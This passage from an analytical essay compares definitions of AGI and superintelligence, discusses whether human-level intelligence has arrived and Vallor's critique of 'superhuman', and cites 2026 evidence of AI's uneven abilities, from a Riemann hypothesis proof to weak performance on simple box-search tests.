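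The argument doesn't use g or require the machines to resemble people. They could have vast ability in programming and science and still be unable to comfort a friend. But the argument does need a scale on which "10 per cent better" makes sense. Chalmers acknowledges a similar difficulty in his main argument, which can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. Each generation might also improve less than the one before. The benchmark studies provide only limited evidence that abilities grow together, since developers may have improved them separately.

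### Which definitions of AGI build in a human profile

Definitions of AGI use people as a standard in different ways. A definition may base its list of tasks on what people can do, set its passing score by human performance, or require the whole human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Only a definition that requires the whole pattern makes being humanlike part of a system's level of intelligence.

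Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. As Krakauer explains, they base the definition on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, which puts general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) instead classifies systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. OpenAI's charter, which Vallor quotes in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

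| Definition or measure | What people supply | Is a human profile necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict AGI | Tasks, pass mark and upper limit | Yes, and a system that does much better than a normal person fails |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A list of human abilities and a pass mark | In part, since it must have the breadth of an educated adult but may exceed one |
| Google DeepMind's levels | A range of tasks to perform | No |
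| OpenAI's charter | The work that people pay for | No |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Neither tasks nor pass mark | No |

A definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues helps identify what a machine lacks, because it covers abilities, such as memory, that a test of finished work might miss. But a machine could achieve the same goals without one of those abilities and still score lower for lacking it. It would also get no credit for an ability that people don't have. A superintelligence could meet any of these definitions, though it would have to hold back to meet strict AGI.

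### Whether human-level intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think the conclusion is straightforward once we make fair comparisons and avoid judging machines by human peculiarities. For example, no person is an expert in every field, so a machine shouldn't have to be one. In a passage quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), they also criticise sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure "just beyond current achievements".

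One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* objected that a large enough look-up table, like Block's machine, could do any task that involves typed questions and answers without being intelligent. The commenter added that the origin of behaviour is relevant evidence. We normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should be more careful in a shop full of convincing imitations. These are good reasons not to infer a human-like mind from human-level results, but they don't lower the machine's level of intelligence if level means success in achieving goals.

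Another commenter thought that matching people was too low a standard for language models, because they have far more data, memory and energy than any person. The commenter compared it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring it against a bird, and announcing that we have achieved flight. This objection concerns efficiency rather than level of intelligence, since a machine that finds a proof has still found it even if it used a thousand times as much energy as a person would.

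A third asked what the intelligent thing is. It could be GPT-5, one conversation with GPT-5, or all the electrical activity that runs such programs. Tests of ability can avoid this question by specifying the model, tools and time limit, but it is harder to avoid in a comparison with "a human mind".

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system can have general intelligence in the ordinary sense, by being flexible across many subjects, without meeting any of the stricter definitions of AGI. The claim in Nature is most plausible in that ordinary sense, and less so if "almost all cognitive tasks" includes whole jobs as well as questions that take a few minutes.

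### What "superhuman" leaves out

The philosopher Shannon Vallor rejects measuring intelligence by performance on tasks. She asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio why he calls AI "superhuman" when it lacks consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks", and Vallor replies that much of human life is not a task. For example, she says that someone who looks for the most efficient solution when playing with their child is "doing it wrong".

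Vallor takes "superhuman" to mean having human qualities to a greater degree. In her view, Superman is superhuman because he loves, doubts and grieves as we do, only more intensely, not because he can fly, which a rocket can also do. She observes that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us. She also fears that people who get used to the word will come to see themselves as slow machines for completing tasks.

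Vallor's objection is partly about the word "superhuman", which people apply to chess programs without implying that the programs grieve. Some of what she values also affects how well someone achieves goals. A judge needs moral insight to reach fair decisions, and a test of judging could in principle measure this. But the experience of playing with a child, or of caring how a decision turns out, is not an achievement that a test could score. A system could therefore meet the usual definitions of superintelligence and still lack what Vallor considers most important about people. In her sense of the word, only a superintelligence with a human-like mind would be superhuman.

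### The uneven abilities of AI in late 2026

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude and released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

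In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

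OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the staff standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. So models with similar general scores can differ a good deal at real work.

Some tasks that are easy for people have also been hard for machines. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychologists' tests of basic mental abilities. In one, the player opens boxes to look for a hidden token, which moves after it is found to a box that hasn't held it before. A good player finds the token every time without opening boxes that can't contain it. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves.

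The ten models always had such a record, but several scored close to zero when they saw a harder version of the game as pictures. Adding a written description that contained no new information raised GPT-5's score in one version from 0.63 to 0.99. The models had trouble using information that was in front of them, unlike people, who mainly had trouble remembering what had happened. The best models matched or outperformed people when all the information was in text.

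The versions of the tests that were hard for people also tended to be hard for two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The match was about as consistent as that between one person and another. The other eight models showed little or no such agreement. All ten were from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may have fewer problems with pictures. The human sample was also very small.

Such extremes seldom occur together in people. A mathematician who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly keep track of a dozen boxes, and could probably learn to pick out the main finding of a report. (The version of Claude that found the proof may differ from those in the other tests, but all are language models.) Today's AI therefore provides real examples of very high ability without a human ability profile, although its weaknesses mean it is not yet a superintelligence.

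These examples can't show that a human-like superintelligence is impossible, because they come from one family of designs, which developers train mainly to be useful. Nobody has tried to build a system that keeps the human profile of abilities but raises every one of them. The first aeroplanes didn't flap their wings, but that didn't prove that a flapping machine couldn't fly. Ruling out a human-like superintelligence would require finding a feature of human minds that prevents them from becoming much more capable, and the weaknesses of language models are not evidence of such a feature.
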